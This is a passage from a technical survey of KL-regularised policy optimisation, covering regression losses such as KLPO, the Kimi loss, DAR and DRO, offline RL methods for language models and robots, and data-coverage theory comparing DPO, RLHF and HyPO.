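4. Substituting this value leaves the variance of r − βℓ as the loss. Training therefore tries to make r − βℓ the same for every response to a prompt.

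Statisticians call step 3 profiling. In the three-reply example with the original rewards and β = 1, the variance falls from 0.61 to zero as the constant rises from the average reward to the soft value.

The regression also avoids the importance weights that policy gradients need for old data. A policy gradient averages over the current policy's responses. To use the sampler's responses instead, it must weight each one by π(y|x)/μ(y|x), which is a product over all the tokens. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, this weight is about 21,000. PPO clips the ratios to limit them, but this biases the update.

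The equation in step 1 must hold for each response, however often it appears in the data, so the regression needs no correction for frequency as long as the data cover every response. Zhang shows that the regression's gradient is the policy gradient with the importance weight removed. The sampler's probabilities still enter through ℓ, but as a logarithm, so the 1,000 small changes add up to 10 instead of multiplying to 21,000. The two gradients agree when π = μ. Once the policies differ, the regression no longer follows the gradient of the regularised objective, although both methods have the same optimum if the network can represent it.

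For whole responses, KLPO needs several samples per prompt or a separate estimate of the constant, because the average over a single response is that response's own value. A token-level version avoids this by replacing the reward with the sampler's advantage for each token. Advantages average to zero, so the constant is β times the KL between the sampler's and the policy's next-token distributions, which can be calculated at each position.

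The advantages are unknown, but the final reward R can replace them. For each token, the update takes the gradient of the token's log-probability, subtracts that gradient's average under the sampler, and multiplies the result by R − βℓ. The subtraction removes any effect of a constant reward, and the −βℓ term lowers the multiplier as the token's probability rises. The method therefore needs only one response per prompt and no value network.

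Calculating the average gradient exactly requires the sampler's full next-token distribution at every position. Drawing a few extra tokens from the sampler gives an estimate that is correct on average, while keeping only the most likely tokens reduces computation but introduces bias. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work, so the case for KLPO currently rests on its derivations. Except in special cases, KLPO's token-level version also has a different target policy from the Gibbs policy over whole responses.

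### REBEL, SPPO, GPO, BPO and AWR

Zhang uses the same regression to relate five earlier methods, and separates the objective each one derives from the loss it minimises in practice.

- REBEL regresses the difference between two responses' log-ratios on the difference between their rewards. This is KLPO for whole responses with the constant fitted on pairs, since averaging squared differences over all pairs is another way to compute a variance.
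- Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) uses a response's win rate against the sampler as the reward. Its exact objective is a regression with the true normaliser, which gives a constant of ½ + β KL(μ || π*), where π* is the Gibbs policy for the win rate. The practical loss uses ½. In the three-reply example, the exact constant is 0.51 at β = 1 and 0.62 at β = 0.1, so the approximation gets worse as β falls.
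- General preference optimisation (GPO), which is separate from the similarly named loss family of Tang and colleagues, uses an average preference score. Such scores can describe cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The exact objective again includes the normaliser, and the practical loss sets its logarithm to zero.
- Bellman policy optimisation (BPO) uses the sampler's advantage for each token. Its exact loss equals token-level KLPO when the next state depends only on the text so far, but its practical loss makes several approximations.
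- AWR aims for the same Gibbs policy but fits it by weighted imitation instead of regression.

BPO avoids estimating each token's advantage by adding up the errors along a response, because the advantages then sum to the final reward minus the prompt's value. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that positive and negative errors cannot hide a bad policy by cancelling in every response. Each token's error averages to zero given the text before it, so if the errors sum to zero for every response, each error must be zero. The exact objective therefore has the same unique optimum as policy mirror descent, which repeats the KL-regularised improvement step with the latest policy as the reference.

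In practice, BPO keeps the total error fixed at its value from the start of the update, so the push doesn't weaken as the policy approaches its target. It also normalises rewards within groups, approximates the KL using only the sampled token, and smooths and clips its weights. Zhang's equivalence result doesn't cover these changes.

### Why "online" training is partly off-policy

Old data are a practical problem for language agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools over many steps. An episode can take minutes and finish at an unpredictable time. To avoid waiting, developers let some machines generate episodes while others update the policy. The policy may therefore change many times before an episode finishes.

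Zhang notes that the probabilities differ even when both sets of machines hold the same parameters. The software that generates text may store numbers at lower precision, use different numerical routines or alter the sampling distribution. The sampler therefore acts as a behaviour policy, as in offline learning, and the learner has to improve on its records. Unlike a fully offline learner, it keeps receiving new data that can correct its mistakes.

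*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) shows how this mismatch can change a policy even when the rewards provide no useful feedback. If every response gets a reward of 1, the policy gradient updates that raise different tokens' probabilities should cancel out on average, leaving the policy unchanged. But they cancel out only if the tokens come from the policy being trained.

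Suppose the policy gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The first token appears more often, so updates raise its probability more often, and the policy moves towards the sampler's distribution. If the constant reward were −1, the policy would move away from that distribution.

Subtracting a group's average reward doesn't remove the drift in general. After a promising start, for example, later tokens still tend to come with above-average rewards. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the average gradient under the sampler at every position, which cancels the drift exactly. KLPO's token-level version uses the same correction and adds the −βℓ term.

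Mixing data from several checkpoints creates another problem, because each checkpoint defines its own Gibbs policy. In the three-reply example at β = 1, training on data from the original reference policy leads to a 53% chance of "Yes, now", while training on data from a checkpoint that has reached 53% leads to 80%. A policy trained on both ends up at a compromise that depends on how much data comes from each, even if the network can represent any policy.

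### The squared loss in Kimi k1.5 and K2

A log-ratio regression has already trained large models. According to Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, the developers of Kimi k1.5 and K2, two Chinese models from 2025, used the loss

½ E[(log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) − (r(x, y) − r̄(x))/β)²],

where μ generated the responses and r̄ is the average reward for the prompt. This is the regression from step 2 of KLPO, apart from scaling, with the average reward in place of the soft value. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the larger model as having a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time, and a reinforcement learning stage that includes real and simulated environments.

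The average reward is close to the soft value only when β is large, so Xu and colleagues worked out which policy the Kimi loss produces. In the three-reply example at β = 1, that policy gives "Yes, now" a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.53. The gap is much larger for a hard problem with pass-or-fail rewards. With a success rate of 5% and β = 0.05, the Gibbs policy succeeds almost every time, while the policy that minimises the Kimi loss succeeds 74% of the time.

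Xu and colleagues prove that this policy exactly maximises reward minus two penalties: the usual KL term and a multiple of the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (π/μ − 1)² over the sampler's responses. The chi-squared penalty remains substantial even when β is close to zero, and it slows training most when success is rare.

The slower updates make training more stable. Suppose one of 16 sampled responses succeeds and β = 0.05. Estimating the normaliser from those samples gives a training target in which each failed response is about 30 million times less likely. Using the average reward instead gives a target in which each is only 3.5 times less likely.

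To test the loss on stale data, Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems and used each batch of responses for 16 updates. They compared the loss with two policy-gradient methods, GRPO and GSPO, which score each response relative to others for the same prompt and use clipped importance weights. GRPO calculates a weight for each token, while GSPO calculates one for the whole response. The table shows average scores on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, with the β that scored best for each model.

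| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Kimi loss | 19.6% | 44.0% |

A policy gradient that used fresh responses for every update reached 18.5% with the smaller model, but training took more than four times as long per token. The version that estimated the normaliser from samples was highly unstable and could collapse, even with a much larger β. These results suggest that the regression works well with somewhat stale data. GSPO, which uses importance weighting, did equally well on the larger model, so the results don't show that the regression is always better.

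As in MPO, the reference policy changes during training, so the penalty limits each step but doesn't keep the policy near the original model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that repeated Gibbs updates of this kind converge to the original policy restricted to its highest-reward responses.

Developers who want both effects can use two penalties. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, penalise departures from the original model with weight α and departures from the current sampler with weight β. They fit the resulting target by weighted imitation, with the weights

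(π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x))^(α/(α+β)) × exp(A(x, y)/(α+β)).

The first factor reduces the weight of responses that the sampler produces much more often than the original model did. The method generates new responses each round and caps the combined weights.

In a summarisation test with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the new method's summaries beat the reference summaries 98% of the time, compared with 80% for RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, and 78% for DPO with newly generated pairs. But the new method's summaries were about 50% longer than RLOO's, and fine-tuning on the best of several samples also reached 98% with even longer summaries. On a helpfulness test, where the new method's responses were slightly shorter than RLOO's, its lead was smaller, with a win rate of 93% compared with 88% for RLOO. Weighted imitation can therefore compete with policy gradients when it keeps receiving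 fresh data, but length may account for much of its lead in summarisation.

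## What has each field borrowed from the other, and did it work?

The two fields have often borrowed from each other. Direct Advantage Regression (DAR), by He and colleagues, adapts AWR to language models. Researchers have also fine-tuned language models with value functions from offline reinforcement learning and trained robot policies with losses from preference learning. Most of these methods beat their baselines, but they usually also change the feedback, the critic or the source of the actions, so a higher score doesn't show that the borrowed loss is responsible.

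### Offline learning from conversations

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained dialogue models on a fixed batch of conversations with people. After collecting the conversations, they computed several reward functions from them and learned from each without gathering new data. The models had 20,000 actions to choose from at each step. To avoid overestimating rare actions, they measured how uncertain the Q-values were and used a lower bound as the training target, a form of pessimism. In live conversations with people, the models did significantly better than those from earlier offline methods.

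Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, adapted IQL to text. Their method, ILQL, treats each token as an action. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model to imitate the dataset. This model is the reference policy.
2. Train a second model to predict Q and V at each token, using IQL's two losses.
3. Add a loss that lowers the Q-values of tokens that don't appear in the data. For text, this CQL-style penalty is the same as the ordinary cross-entropy loss for predicting the next token.
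4. When generating text, multiply the reference policy's probability for each token by exp((Q − V)/β), then rescale the probabilities to add to one.

Step 4 applies the Gibbs formula directly. The normaliser is impractical to compute for whole responses, but for one token it is only a sum over the vocabulary.

In the main test, a model asks questions about a hidden image and loses a point for every turn that another model can't identify the image from the answers. A second reward also takes off points whenever the answer is "yes" or "no", and a third extends this to other uninformative answers such as "I can't tell". The table shows average scores; closer to zero is better. One-step learning uses the values of the behaviour policy instead of improving them repeatedly.

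| Reward | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on the best data | One-step learning | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the image | −5.25 | −5.07 | −5.14 | −5.21 |
| Also avoid yes/no answers | −10.85 | −7.48 | −5.91 | −5.57 |
| Also avoid other uninformative answers | −15.16 | −9.13 | −7.63 | −6.57 |

With the first reward, the methods are nearly tied because the human questioners were already close to optimal at the original task. ILQL clearly outperforms fine-tuning when the reward differs from what the questioners were trying to do. One-step learning accounts for about nine-tenths of that gain, and repeated improvement accounts for the rest.

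Repeated improvement matters more when a good strategy starts the same way as many bad ones. Snell and colleagues built a dataset with this property for Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle. One-step learning gave higher values to the moves that looked safer on average, while ILQL gave higher values to the moves that led to the best play.

They also compared other offline algorithms on the second reward and reported each one's best score from a search over settings. CQL scored −7.32. A method adapted from Jaques and colleagues scored −10.05, barely better than plain fine-tuning.

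In another test, the models wrote replies to Reddit comments, and a classifier scored the replies by predicting whether they would get a positive number of upvotes. ILQL trained on real upvotes scored 9.83 out of 10, compared with 6.23 for one-step learning and 7.06 for fine-tuning on upvoted comments. On a separate toxicity scale, the same ILQL model averaged −5, the score for "moderately toxic", with no variation. This suggests that it had settled on a narrow kind of comment, so its high upvote score may partly reflect weaknesses in the classifier.

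### Advantage weights for language models

AWR itself was harder to transfer. When Snell and colleagues used ILQL's values to train a policy with AWR's exponential weights, the best score on the second reward was −5.96, close to −5.57. But the scores varied about six times as much between settings, probably because the exponential weights made the training gradients noisy.

DAR makes training more stable by generating fresh responses, rescaling the advantages to a standard deviation of 1, and capping the weights. In their main tests, He and colleagues used a combined temperature of 0.05 and a cap of 20, so a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap. One that is 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05, 400 times smaller. The penalty for moving away from the original model adjusts these weights, but in practice DAR comes close to copying the better responses equally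 and ignoring the rest.

This helps explain why simply fine-tuning on the best of four responses matched DAR's win rate for summaries. The two methods differ more on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. DAR raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 8.40 to 8.53, while best-of-four fine-tuning reached 8.42. RLOO, the simpler policy-gradient method, reached 8.50, which differs from DAR's score by less than the variation between runs.

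Some of DAR's larger leads come from uneven comparisons. PPO won only 66% of summary comparisons, slightly less than DPO trained on a fixed dataset. He and colleagues searched for PPO settings using only the helpfulness dataset, and they acknowledge that they didn't find good settings for all three tasks. DAR's advantage over online DPO reflects a change in feedback as well as method, because DAR learned from numerical scores and DPO from choices between responses. The language model that provided both kinds of feedback agreed with human labels more often when it scored responses separately than when it chose between them (75% versus 71% for summaries). RLOO is a better comparison because it used the same scores as DAR.

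### Learning from single ratings

Users often rate a single response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Logs of these ratings resemble ordinary offline reinforcement learning data, with one action and one reward per situation. DPO can't use them directly because it needs two responses to the same prompt to cancel the normaliser.

Direct reward optimisation (DRO) learns the soft value instead. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, start from the rearranged Gibbs formula and minimise

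½ E[(r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²]

over logged responses. One network represents the policy and another represents V. The loss is zero when π is the Gibbs policy and V is the soft value. They prove that this is the only solution if the data include exactly the responses that the reference policy can give.

Besides reducing noise, V accounts for differences in reward level between prompts. Suppose two prompts have the same three possible replies, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the first prompt and 5, 6 and 7 for the second. At β = 1, the soft values are 1.03 and 6.03, and the Gibbs policy is the same for both prompts. If the loss used 3.53 for both, it would push down the probability of every reply to the first prompt and push up the probability of every reply to the second. Neither is possible, since each prompt's probabilities must add to one.

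Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that doesn't learn a separate value for each prompt. They trained models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, and used the language model PaLM 2 to judge the responses. DRO's responses won 63% of comparisons against KTO's when both methods used the smaller model, and 58% when both used the larger one.

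The comparison tuned KTO's temperature over three values but used DRO's default of 1, which was also the best of the same three values for DRO. KTO's best temperature was 5, the highest tried, so a higher one might have worked better. More importantly, DRO used the numerical ratings, while KTO used only whether each rating was above its batch average. Part of DRO's lead could therefore come from the extra information.

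Tests of DRO's design also complicate the explanation. The table shows how often each version beat the supervised model after a shorter training run.

| | Separate policy and value networks | One shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Several values per batch | 77% | 56% |
| One value for the whole batch | 72% | 58% |

The distinguishing feature of DRO's derivation is that it requires a value for each prompt, but replacing these values with one per batch lowers the win rate by only about 5 points. An implementation choice, sharing one network between the policy and the value function, lowers it by 14 to 21 points, although the equation gives no reason to expect this.

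The experiments also don't fully test learning from single ratings, because the same prompt could appear with several rated responses. With only one response per prompt, a flexible value network could memorise each rating and leave the policy nothing to learn.

### Advantages for steps of reasoning

Direct Advantage Policy Optimization applies a similar regression to individual steps in a solution. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, treat each line of a solution as an action, because a reward for the final answer doesn't show which lines helped. For mathematics, they use this procedure:

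1. The original model writes 128 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, and the researchers keep six per problem, with as even a mix of right and wrong answers as possible.
2. From each intermediate line, the model completes the solution 16 times. The fraction of correct answers estimates the value of having reached that line.
3. A critic learns to predict these fractions.
4. The critic scores several possible next lines. Each line's advantage is its score minus the average.
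5. The policy learns by regressing each line's log-ratio on its advantage divided by β.

As in IQL, the critic is fully trained before policy training begins, which avoids the instability of training both together. The advantages are based on what happens when the original model completes the solution, so each round is a single improvement step, as in AWR with a fixed dataset.

On a test set of competition problems, the method improved all seven models by 1.0 to 7.6 percentage points. The largest gain took an 8-billion-parameter model from 52.7% to 60.3%. Three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning gained 1.0 to 1.7 points. Another model rose from 41.9% to 46.9% after one round and to 50.5% after a second. Results on other tests were less consistent. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's score on Minerva Math fell from 26.5% to 23.5%.

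The regression targets can't form an exact Gibbs policy. Liu and colleagues point out that they usually sum to more than one, because they use the average score in place of the soft value. The targets can also be extreme: at β = 0.01, one of the two settings used, a next line that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points has a target 22,000 times its original probability. The equation shows which lines should become more likely, but how much the model changes probably depends mostly on how long it trains.

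The result tables compare each trained model only with its original version, so they don't show whether the method beats DPO, DRO or simply fine-tuning on the correct solutions among the 128 samples. Some of the improvement could also have come from the critic, whose scores may have passed on knowledge from the specialised mathematics model it started from. That model solved 83% of the test problems, many more than several of the models the critic helped to train.

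### Pairwise regression for robots

Behavior Preference Regression (BPR) applies a technique from preference learning to offline reinforcement learning. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt use the DPO substitution to cancel the normaliser, but they need no human preferences. Like REBEL, BPR fits the size of the difference between two options instead of only predicting which is better.

BPR appears to reverse the usual objective. The usual method rewards high Q-values and penalises leaving the behaviour policy μ. BPR rewards actions that are likely under μ, using log μ as the reward, and penalises leaving a policy proportional to exp(Q). With a penalty weight of λ, the solution is

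π*(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)) μ(a|s)^(1/λ).

All the main results use λ = 1, which makes the solution μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)). This is the ordinary Gibbs policy with temperature 1, so reversing the roles doesn't change the target.

BPR reaches the target differently from weighted imitation. It samples two actions from the current policy and trains the difference in their log-probabilities to match the difference in Q + log μ. It can therefore learn from actions that are not in the data, but it relies on the critic's values for them. Both actions come from the current policy, so the average update points in the same direction as an ordinary KL-regularised policy gradient. This makes the loss closer to established actor-critic methods than its derivation suggests.

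The table gives average scores on D4RL's simulated robot tasks and on a related benchmark where the policy takes camera images as input. ReBRAC is a refined version of TD3+BC.

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 77 | 63 | – |
| Extreme Q-learning, tuned for each dataset | 84 | 70 | – |
| ReBRAC, tuned for each dataset | 88 | 77 | 43 |
| BPR | 91 | 83 | 44 |

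The tuning favoured the two strongest baselines, since BPR used λ = 1 throughout. But Srinivasan and Knottenbelt took the baseline D4RL scores from earlier papers, whose methods differ from BPR in more than the policy loss. BPR also trains a flexible model of the behaviour policy, which can represent several ways of acting in the same state. BPR did worse than plain imitation on the three humanoid datasets with camera images, averaging 14 against 17.

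A further experiment separates some of these effects by having BPR use values of the behaviour policy instead of improving them repeatedly. The average score fell only from 83 to 80 on six locomotion datasets, but from 78 to 29 on the four larger AntMaze datasets. Both versions used the same policy loss, so the full method's high AntMaze scores depend heavily on better value estimates. An earlier one-step method scored about 0 on those mazes. The simplified BPR may have scored higher because of its loss, its two critics or its behaviour model.

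### Preferred actions for diffusion policies

DPO can also use preferences that a critic generates. *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion policy, which gradually turns random noise into an action and can represent several separate good actions in the same state.

The method first trains a critic with IQL's losses and a diffusion policy that imitates the data. For each logged state, it samples ten actions from the imitation policy and keeps the one with the highest Q-value. It then compares that action with the logged one and labels whichever has the higher Q-value as preferred. Finally, it trains a second diffusion policy on these preferences with the DPO loss, using the imitation policy as the reference.

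The closest baseline also combines a diffusion policy with an IQL critic, but improves the policy by weighted regression on logged actions. The table shows a running average of performance over ten consecutive checkpoints and the performance of the best checkpoint from the whole run, chosen by testing in the simulator.

| Tasks | Weighted regression, running average | Preferred actions, running average | Weighted regression, best checkpoint | Preferred actions, best checkpoint |
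|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 59 | 68 | 79 | 81 |
| AntMaze | 73 | 80 | 89 | 97 |
| Turning a pen | 71 | 81 | 134 | 122 |

On locomotion, the preference method did slightly worse by both measures. Its lead on the kitchen tasks nearly disappeared when the methods were compared at their best checkpoints, which suggests that it helped there mostly by making training steadier. On the pen tasks, weighted regression reached a higher peak but didn't sustain it.

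The preference method also learns from newly sampled actions, which weighted regression doesn't use. Performance on a kitchen task fell when Zhang and colleagues chose a middling or low-scoring sample instead of the best of the ten, so a fair test of the DPO loss would give both methods the same actions.

The labels also discard information, because they record which of two actions the critic scores higher but not by how much. The loss includes a fixed probability that each label is wrong, to allow for the critic's mistakes. If that probability is 0.4, the loss for a single pair is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, whether the Q-values differ by 0.01 or by 10. The trained policy is therefore not generally the Gibbs policy for the critic's Q-values. Performance on one of the large mazes improved as the assumed error rate rose from 0 to 0.4, so ignoring the size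 of the differences may help when the critic is unreliable.

### Learning control from comparisons

People can also compare short clips of a robot's behaviour. The usual approach learns a reward function from their choices and then runs an offline RL algorithm. Two methods from 2023 skip the separate reward model, as DPO does for language models.

*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) rearranges the soft Bellman equation to compute the reward implied by a Q-function at each step, Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]. It trains the Q-function so that the implied rewards fit people's choices, while also moving it towards the optimal Q-function for those rewards. On robotics benchmarks, it performed about as well as methods with two to ten times as many parameters. However, the implied rewards change throughout training, which sometimes made learning less stable than with a fixed reward.

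*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) also changes the assumption about what people prefer. Suppose a robot walks towards its goal in one clip and away from it in another, but doesn't reach it in either. If the only reward is for arriving, both clips have a total reward of 0, and a reward-based model predicts that people will have no preference. The first clip contains better choices, so its actions have higher advantages under the optimal policy. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) therefore assumes that people compare the sums of these advantages.

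In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the optimal advantage is β log π*(a|s), so the policy can replace the advantage function. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and those in another clip 0.4 and 0.25. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, so with β = 1 and no discounting, the model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% of the time. Training uses ordinary supervised learning to adjust the policy so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

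CPL needs neither a reward model nor a critic, and it avoids the bootstrapping errors of offline Q-learning. But it relies on its assumption about human choices, and it has no reward to optimise further if conditions change. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version of CPL's loss, called CPL-KL, to learn safer policies from fixed data.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

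A high benchmark score doesn't necessarily show that a method has learned what people prefer. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that offline algorithms can learn good behaviour from wrong rewards, even when every reward is zero or every reward's sign is flipped. The experiments used D4RL locomotion tasks and Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

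The explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. Suppose a dataset contains long runs in which a robot walks steadily and short runs that end when it falls. A pessimistic algorithm gives low values to situations the data don't cover, including whatever would follow a fall. Even if every reward is zero, the best policy is then to stay where there is plenty of data, which means continuing to walk. The paper calls this tendency a survival instinct and the helpful pattern in the data a positive data bias.

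This weakens the evidence from offline preference benchmarks that use the same datasets. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt list scores for Preference Transformer, which learns rewards from human comparisons. On the two medium-sized AntMaze datasets, it scored 70 and 65, close to the 71 and 70 that IQL achieved with the true rewards. Showing that the comparisons conveyed almost all the necessary information would require a control experiment in which researchers train the same algorithm with constant, random and reversed preferences. If the scores stayed high, the data and the algorithm's pessimism would explain most of the performance.

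The single-step Gibbs policy doesn't have this protection. With a constant reward, it equals the reference policy. In the original three-reply example at β = 1, reversing the rewards gives it an expected true reward of 0.26, compared with 0.70 for the reference policy. The survival instinct depends on avoiding actions that lead to unfamiliar situations later, so a KL penalty on single responses can't produce it.

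Language experiments can still have a similar problem when the original data or model is already good. On the first reward in the image-guessing test, plain fine-tuning, which ignores the reward, scored −5.25, and ILQL scored −5.21. A good score on that task is therefore weak evidence that a method can learn from rewards. The tests that penalised uninformative answers gave better evidence, because copying the data no longer worked.

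## How much must the data cover, and why does fresh data help?

A learned reward is most reliable for responses that are common in its training data, but training then moves the policy towards other responses. The coverage coefficient measures how large this mismatch can get. For a policy π and a data-generating policy μ, it is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts x and responses y.

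In the clinic example, 500 of the 904 recorded patients got treatment A and 4 got treatment C. A policy that always gives A has a coefficient of 904/500 ≈ 1.8, and one that always gives C has a coefficient of 904/4 = 226.

### Three coverage conditions

Theoretical guarantees differ in which policies the data must cover:

- Single-policy coverage limits the coefficient of one policy, usually the optimal policy π*.
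- All-policy coverage limits the coefficient of every policy that the learner could choose.
- KL-ball coverage limits the coefficient of every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

Suppose the data in the three-reply example come from the reference policy. At β = 1, the Gibbs policy raises the probability of "Yes, now" from 0.2 to 0.529, so its coefficient is 2.6. A policy that always answers "Yes, now" has a coefficient of 5, the largest possible. Policies with a KL no larger than the Gibbs policy's 0.32 can raise the reply's probability to at most about 0.56, which gives a coefficient of 2.8.

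There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible text responses of 100 tokens, so at least one must have a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less. If the learner can choose any policy, the all-policy coefficient is therefore at least 10⁴⁷⁰.

Limiting the KL helps only partly. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that a policy with a modest KL can still have an exponentially large probability ratio. With a KL of 1, a policy can raise a response's probability from one in a million to about 9.5%, a ratio of 95,000.

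### Why coverage multiplies reward errors

Let r̂ be the learned reward, π̂ the best policy for it, and e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) the error for response y. Three steps connect the error on the data to the quality of π̂:

1. Under the learned reward, π̂ scores at least as well as π*. Each policy pays the same KL penalty under the true and learned rewards, so the penalties cancel. The shortfall of π̂ in true score is therefore at most its average error minus the average error under π*.
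2. Training controls the average of e(y)² over μ. To get the average over another policy π, we multiply and divide by μ(y): Σ π(y) e(y)² = Σ μ(y) (π(y)/μ(y)) e(y)² ≤ C Σ μ(y) e(y)², where C is the coverage coefficient of π.
3. An average error is never larger than the square root of the average squared error. If the average squared error on the data is ε, the average error under π is at most √(Cε).

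Step 2 is a change of measure, and it can't be improved in general. Suppose one response makes up a thousandth of the data, its learned reward is off by 1, and all other learned rewards are exact. The average squared error is then 0.001 on the data and 1 for a policy that always gives this response, which is exactly 1,000 times as large.

Preference comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the same argument applies to pairs of responses. The probability ratios of the two responses multiply, so the bound becomes C√ε.

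The shortfall depends on how well the data cover both π* and π̂. Good coverage of π* is not enough for this argument, because errors in the reward can lead π̂ to favour responses that the data cover poorly. Pessimism can remove the need for good coverage of π̂.

### A case where DPO fails

Song and colleagues use an example with three responses to show that DPO needs all-policy coverage. The reference policy sometimes gives y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. Suppose training leaves the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ too low by a small amount δ. Their probabilities are then exp(−δ/β) times their values under π*, and the missing probability must go to y₃.

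With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the policy gives y₃ a probability of 9.5%. The average squared error on the data is only 0.0001, but the KL from the reference policy is infinite because the reference policy never produces y₃. The policy's score, which is reward minus β times KL, is therefore minus infinity.

The example even assumes more accuracy than comparisons can guarantee, since an equal error in both implicit rewards cancels out of the DPO loss. Song and colleagues construct a similar failure for IPO. But they also prove that if all-policy coverage holds with coefficient C, DPO's shortfall is at most a constant times C√ε.

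The infinite KL is an idealisation, because language models normally give every token some probability. If the reference probability of y₃ were one in a million, raising it to 9.5% would add about 1 to the KL, or 0.1 to the penalty at β = 0.1. If the reference probability were 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, raising it to 9.5% would add about 103 to the KL and 10 to the penalty, which far outweighs rewards of around 1. The severity of the failure therefore depends on how unlikely the new responses were under the reference policy.

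### What bounded rewards do for RLHF

RLHF avoids the infinite KL if the reward model's outputs are bounded. Suppose every learned reward is between −R and R. The trained policy must score at least as well as the reference policy on expected learned reward minus β times the KL. Changing the policy can raise the expected learned reward by at most 2R, so the KL can't exceed 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. KL-ball coverage within this limit is then enough to keep the shortfall to at most a constant times C√ε, where C is now the KL-ball coefficient.

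This separation depends on the reward being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way if the reward model could give y₃ an unlimited reward. They consider that unrealistic because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

But Song and colleagues show that DPO would have the same kind of guarantee if it were also limited to policies with a KL of at most 2R/β. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves, under idealised assumptions, that DPO and RLHF are equivalent when their reward and policy classes match, regardless of coverage. The separation therefore comes from restricting the rewards in one method but not the other.

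A bounded reward can also be badly wrong. In the earlier example with a reward of 2 for one response in a million and 0 for the rest, the Gibbs policy at β = 0.1 nearly always gives the rare response. Suppose the 2 is a mistake and the true reward is 0. The average squared error on the data is only 0.000004. Subtracting 1 from all the learned rewards puts them between −1 and 1 without changing the policy, so R = 1, and the policy's KL of about 14 is well within the limit of 20.

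This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the KL-ball coefficient in the example is a million, which makes the bound too large to be useful. For text, the coefficient can be much larger. A policy with a KL of 20 from the reference can give about 2% of its probability to a response whose reference probability is 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so the KL-ball coefficient can be within a factor of about 50 of the all-policy one. Song and colleagues assume the KL-ball coefficient is reasonably small. Their result shows that bounded rewards protect RLHF from an infinite penalty, but a useful guarantee still requires good coverage or a model that generalises well.

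### Adding fresh samples to DPO

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), also from Song and colleagues, gives DPO more direct control over the KL. Each update combines the usual DPO loss on labelled pairs with a KL penalty estimated from new responses that the current policy generates. HyPO needs neither labels for the new responses nor a reward model. In the three-response example, y₃ would soon appear among the new responses, and the penalty would lower its probability.

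Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using two sizes of the Pythia language model. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
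| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

The reductions in KL are large compared with the variation between runs. The gain in win rate is clearer for the larger model, since the smaller model's results had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for each method. HyPO also kept the KL lower than DPO when Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes over the data.

Results on general chat were mixed. HyPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of responses to instructions, from 26.0% to 30.7%, and DPO raised it to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

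HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on TL;DR. Song and colleagues take this to mean that coverage may not fully explain the advantage of online RLHF, and suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

### Choosing the loss, the reference and the data

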